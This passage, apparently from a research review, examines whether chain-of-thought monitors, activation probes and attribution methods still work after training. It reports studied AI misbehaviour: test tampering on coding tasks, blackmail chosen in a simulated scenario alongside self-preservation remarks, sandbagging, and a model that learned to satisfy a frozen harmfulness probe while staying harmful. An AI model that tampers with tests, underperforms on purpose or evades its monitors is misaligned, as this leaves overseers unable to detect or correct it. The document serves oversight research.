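Shared blind spots also distort any estimate of how many cases were missed. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the rounds catch n₁ and n₂ animals, with m in both, the estimate is n₁·n₂/m. If the monitor and the 70% check miss cases independently, they have about 2.1 runs in common on average, and the estimate is 3 · 42 / 2.1 = 60, which is correct. If the 10% check's 6 runs include all 3 of the monitor's, the estimate is 3 · 6 / 3 = 6, which is ten times too low even though the two checks agree well.

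Under all four views, developers need a check that still works after training. Even those who keep the chain of thought out of the reward have to find out whether it has changed through spillover. A check's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterward, since the monitor's recall in this example fell from 95% to 5%.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Removal tests are the most direct check, but they can mislead when the altered input is unlike the model's training data. If the coding model stops editing the test once the line with the date is removed, that line may have influenced the edits, or the model may have stopped because the file was damaged.

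Training can make the problem worse. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) concerns models that game removal scores. For example, a model could learn to lose confidence whenever the highlighted passage is missing and stay confident whenever only that passage remains. Its explanations would score well on both of *ERASER*'s measures, even though its behavior on complete inputs had not changed.

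*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning the model on inputs with parts masked at random, without using any explanation, and then masking at random in the test too. This makes the altered inputs familiar to the model, but the developer is testing a fine-tuned copy that may rely on different things than the original. Developers can instead fill the masked parts with likely content. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires estimating how the features vary together, and that it gives different scores from inserting fixed reference values unless the features are independent.

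The same objection applies to edits of a chain of thought. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in a simulated scenario where blackmail was an option. They inserted sentences expressing, for instance, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. So when a handwritten edit has no effect, the model may have ignored it because it wouldn't have written that sentence itself.

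Models also tend to restate an idea after someone deletes it from their reasoning. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled the reasoning until the idea no longer reappeared. Remarks about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the decision about whether to blackmail. A developer who took those remarks as the motive for the blackmail would probably have been wrong.

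A test that deletes a hint from the question but keeps the model's reasoning can miss the hint's influence for a different reason. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave increasing amounts of this reasoning to the same model without the hint. The more reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, so its effect remained after it was removed from the question.

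Resampling takes a lot of computation, so it would be convenient if a language model could read the reasoning and mark the steps that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this on math problems in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, using the resampling method that Anwar and colleagues later adopted. In one solution, two sentences began by raising a possible error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable judge models beat a simple baseline at picking out such steps, but fell well short of the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements. A specially trained judge came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right.

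Some correct answers barely depend on the written reasoning. In 61% of responses by a small model in thinking mode, the correct answer was already likely before the first reasoning step and stayed likely throughout. In such cases, editing the reasoning will usually have little effect on the answer, even if the reasoning is accurate.

### A model trained to pass the test

The two conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for a faithful attribution in August 2026 turn the objection about altered inputs into a requirement. For a stated set of interventions, they are:

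- Agreement: for a chosen tolerance ξ, if Δℓ is the observed change in the model's score for the output and Δℓ̂ the predicted one, then |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for interventions of this kind.

They then trained a model to meet the conditions, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring tokens hidden behind a mask. A masked token is therefore familiar to it and can stand for missing information. Just before the output, the model's internal state passes through a layer of concepts, more than 33,000 of them with labels and others without. The score for an output y is then a sum:

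ℓ(y) = Σ꜀ φ꜀(y) + ρ(y)

where φ꜀(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever no concept accounts for. If a concept labeled "unit testing" contributes 3 to the score for editing the test, removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 3.

This agreement is exact, but it covers only the last step of the computation and doesn't show why the concept was active. The concept's label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader would misunderstand what had changed.

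When a check removes a single input token, the result always agrees with the token's score, because the score is the effect of removing that token. Removing several tokens together is a harder check. Suppose two comments in the repository each call the date test outdated, and either is enough to make the coding model edit it. Removing only one comment changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero. The scores add up to zero, which implies that removing both comments would also change nothing, but the model would actually stop editing the test.

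Madsen and colleagues track interpretability with four measures, all of which improved as their models grew. Training directly optimized the properties behind three of them, such as how much of a prediction passes through the concepts. The fourth measures whether the words a concept promotes match its label. No part of the loss targeted that match, so this measure comes closest to a held-out check. However, a language model did the grading, and none of the four measures tests whether a model conceals misbehavior.

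Steerling-8B scored within roughly 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The approach may therefore be practical, but it works best when the constraints are present from pretraining. Madsen and colleagues expect that adding them to a finished model would give weaker guarantees.

### Probes fitted after the run

A developer can fit a new probe to an existing model after training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code and found that a probe fitted at the start lost more accuracy than probes refitted during training.

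*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied this check to models whose loss had contained a probe. For a single probe, each token added

max(0, 1 + z(h))

to the loss, where h is the activation and z the probe's score, positive for harmful or dishonest text. A further penalty limited drift. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. Against a frozen probe, it learned to satisfy the probe and stayed harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, it became much less harmful. A new probe fitted afterward detected harmfulness about as well as one fitted to the original model. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against dishonesty gave a similar result.

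Nanda had worried that repeated refitting would push information into a form that no probe can read. That didn't happen here, even though the gradient passed through the probe. This result is some of the best evidence so far against a complete ban on training with internal signals.

But a new probe also needs labeled examples, and it can only be as good as they are. The researchers used a fixed set of labeled answers to update their probes during training. A new probe fitted to such a set would show that the model still recognizes harmful text it reads, but it might not detect the model's own hidden misbehavior. The retrained Llama also rarely refused outright. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained how to make a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A probe for harmful text should not flag the recipe, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the model misread the request or dodged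 it.

A high score can also be misleading. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used probes on models that were each fine-tuned around a different hidden concept. The probes identified the concept with over 98% accuracy, even from unrelated text. However, examples from the same version of a model could appear in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have recognized the version instead of the concept. Similarly, if a developer takes all the tampering examples from one version of the coding model and all the honest ones from another, a probe could learn to tell the versions apart instead of detecting tampering.

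### Tasks where someone knows the truth

Restoring the original tests told Baker and colleagues which attempts had cheated, without any need to interpret the model. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, built a large set of evaluations around different kinds of known truth. The evaluations come in three types:

- Intervention tests add something to the input, such as a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that it influenced the answer.
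- Process tests use problems with few possible routes to the solution. If the answer is right, the reasoning should show one of them.
- Outcome-property tests concern behavior that researchers can establish from the output or actions, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

The paper found that access to the chain of thought often makes monitoring much more effective than outputs alone.

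OpenAI's monitorability score multiplies a monitor's accuracy on bad runs by its accuracy on innocent ones. In the opening example, the score would fall from 0.95 to 0.05, even as the monitor reported less tampering. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why the score shouldn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, as the common F1 measure does. If a monitor judges 90% of each kind of run correctly, its F1 is 0.64 when 100 of 1,000 runs are bad. When only 10 are bad, its F1 drops to 0.15 although the monitor is no worse, while its monitorability score stays at 0.81.

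Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose a comment calling the date test outdated raises the coding model's rate of test edits from 20 in 100 runs to 80. At least 60 of the 80 edits are then due to the comment, a share of R = (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 edits to the comment, its raw detection rate is t = 0.6. *Monitoring Monitorability* credits it with

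min(1, t/R) = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8

This assumes that all 48 flags fell on edits the comment caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the figure is an upper bound on the share of caused edits that the monitor detects, and give the matching lower bound:

max(0, (t + R − 1)/R) = 0.35/0.75 ≈ 0.47

In that worst case, 20 of the flags were on edits that would have happened anyway, leaving 28 flags for the other 60 edits. OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds the same month.

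The choice of bound can change whether training appears to help. Fu and colleagues trained three models in three ways to describe how such interventions influenced them, and scored each with three monitors. Scores based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations, and those based on the lower bound rose in 26. But on logic questions with a suggested answer, one model's upper-bound score rose by 12 points while its lower-bound score fell by 6, so a developer who published only the upper-bound score would have reported an improvement that may not exist.

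Noise can also create a false decline. Late in one large OpenAI training run, monitorability seemed to drop on a sandbagging test, where a model deliberately underperforms. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to chance. The intervention had almost stopped affecting the model, but the analysis still included every question where it appeared to have any effect. When there is no real effect, about half of the questions will appear to show one by chance. Their new method uses 60% of the samples to decide which questions qualify and the rest to compute the score. Under this method, too few questions qualified after about step 600 to report a result.

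When other researchers ran the hint tests on three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, only 3 to 24% of questions qualified on average, depending on the model and dataset. If different questions qualify before and after training, the two scores don't measure the same thing. Fu and colleagues avoid this by comparing each pair of models only on questions that qualify for both.

The ground truth used to test faithfulness is sometimes wrong. The same researchers rebuilt OpenAI's impossible coding tasks and found that some were possible. One task limited the solution to 96 characters, which was supposed to be impossible because the reference solution had 1,317, but an open model solved it in 93. The evaluation would have counted that solution as cheating. In other attempts, the model increased an absurdly low limit because it reasoned that the limit must be a typo. On the tasks with length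 limits, the score changed by about 17 percentage points depending on which of these attempts counted as cheating. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also found only a weak association between correctness and faithfulness, so a correct answer is not a reliable label for faithful reasoning either.

Measured faithfulness also depends on the grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 chains of thought in which a hint had changed the answer. Matching against a list of phrase patterns classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of language models for the unclear cases raised that to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful. The gap was widest for hints that invite sycophancy, where the version with the panel classified 97% as faithful and Sonnet 54%. One model ranked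 first of twelve under the panel version and seventh under Sonnet. Training that teaches a model to mention hints in passing could therefore appear to improve faithfulness greatly or hardly at all, depending on the grader.

### Do different checks fail together?

Variants of one test are likely to miss the same problems. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) measured the effect of editing a chain of thought in three ways, and the results correlated at 0.67 or more. Tests that work differently agree much less. On one model and one set of logic questions, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found correlations of about 0.10 to 0.30 between its own test and several others, including one that makes the model unlearn the content of its reasoning. Low agreement is necessary for independence, but it doesn't prove that both tests are useful, since two sets of random numbers don't correlate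 either.

How the results of checks change during training matters more. The clearest case of results changing together comes from Anwar and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, where the activation probe and both CoT monitors improved by 9 to 11 percentage points on one set of requests and 3 to 5 on the other two. However, the probe read the activations at the same points in the reasoning, and all three predicted the same labels, so a change that made unsafe responses easier to predict would have helped them all.

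Declines have been less uniform. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, probes kept working after penalties had made the CoT monitor useless. Training against a frozen probe fooled that probe, but when training used updated probes, a new probe could still detect harmfulness afterward. In Ferreira and colleagues' text classifier, the attribution used in the loss improved, while attributions that trace the whole network hardly changed. These results suggest that a check is safest when it measures something different from the signal being optimized. But they come from different models and tasks, and most involve a single penalized signal, so they don't show how many checks would still work after a long training run that rewards many things at once.

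### What outsiders would need to see

After discovering that it had accidentally graded some reasoning, OpenAI reported finding no clear reductions in monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outsider can't judge such a statement without knowing how large a reduction the analysis could have detected.

By a standard calculation, a developer needs about 430 misbehaving runs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of showing that a drop in the monitor's recall from 95% to 90% isn't due to luck. Collecting that many takes more than 7,000 runs per version if the model tampers in 6% of runs, and 430,000 if it tampers in one run in 1,000. The developer could use tasks that provoke more tampering, but would then have to argue that the monitor works equally well on ordinary tasks.

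A claim that training did no harm should therefore come with:

- a list of every reading that entered the prompts, data, loss or reward, with the share of training it affected, including accidental exposure and any drift penalty on the reasoning;
- results for the model before and after, and ideally for a comparison run without the pressure;
- the number of bad runs caught and missed and of innocent runs flagged and cleared, together with how the developer established which were bad;
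- both bounds for intervention tests, the number of questions that qualified, and a range across graders, with their instructions;
- at least one check that reads a different signal, and evidence that it can detect the behavior in the trained model.

Anyone reporting a monitorability score also has to report the rate of misbehavior. Fu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, giving it 4 points when its answer met the target of an intervention and its reasoning said so, and 0 when neither happened. In tests that tempt the model to deceive, the target is the deceptive answer, so a model that deceives openly scores higher than an honest one. This reward suits an experiment on disclosure, but a developer who used it could raise monitorability while making the model behave worse.

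Attribution results need their assumptions stated as well, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this.

The developer should also say how it used the held-out check. If it trains ten versions and releases the one that scores best on the check, that model's score is no longer independent evidence that its explanations are faithful.

OpenAI already publishes part of this. Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score, but withheld tests that rely on private or restricted data. OpenAI also added results to the system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking and three earlier models. Releasing tests lets others repeat the measurements, but the tests can then end up in the training data of later models. An outside body such as AISI would therefore need tests the developer has never seen. It would also need access to the model's unedited reasoning from before and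 after the training in question.
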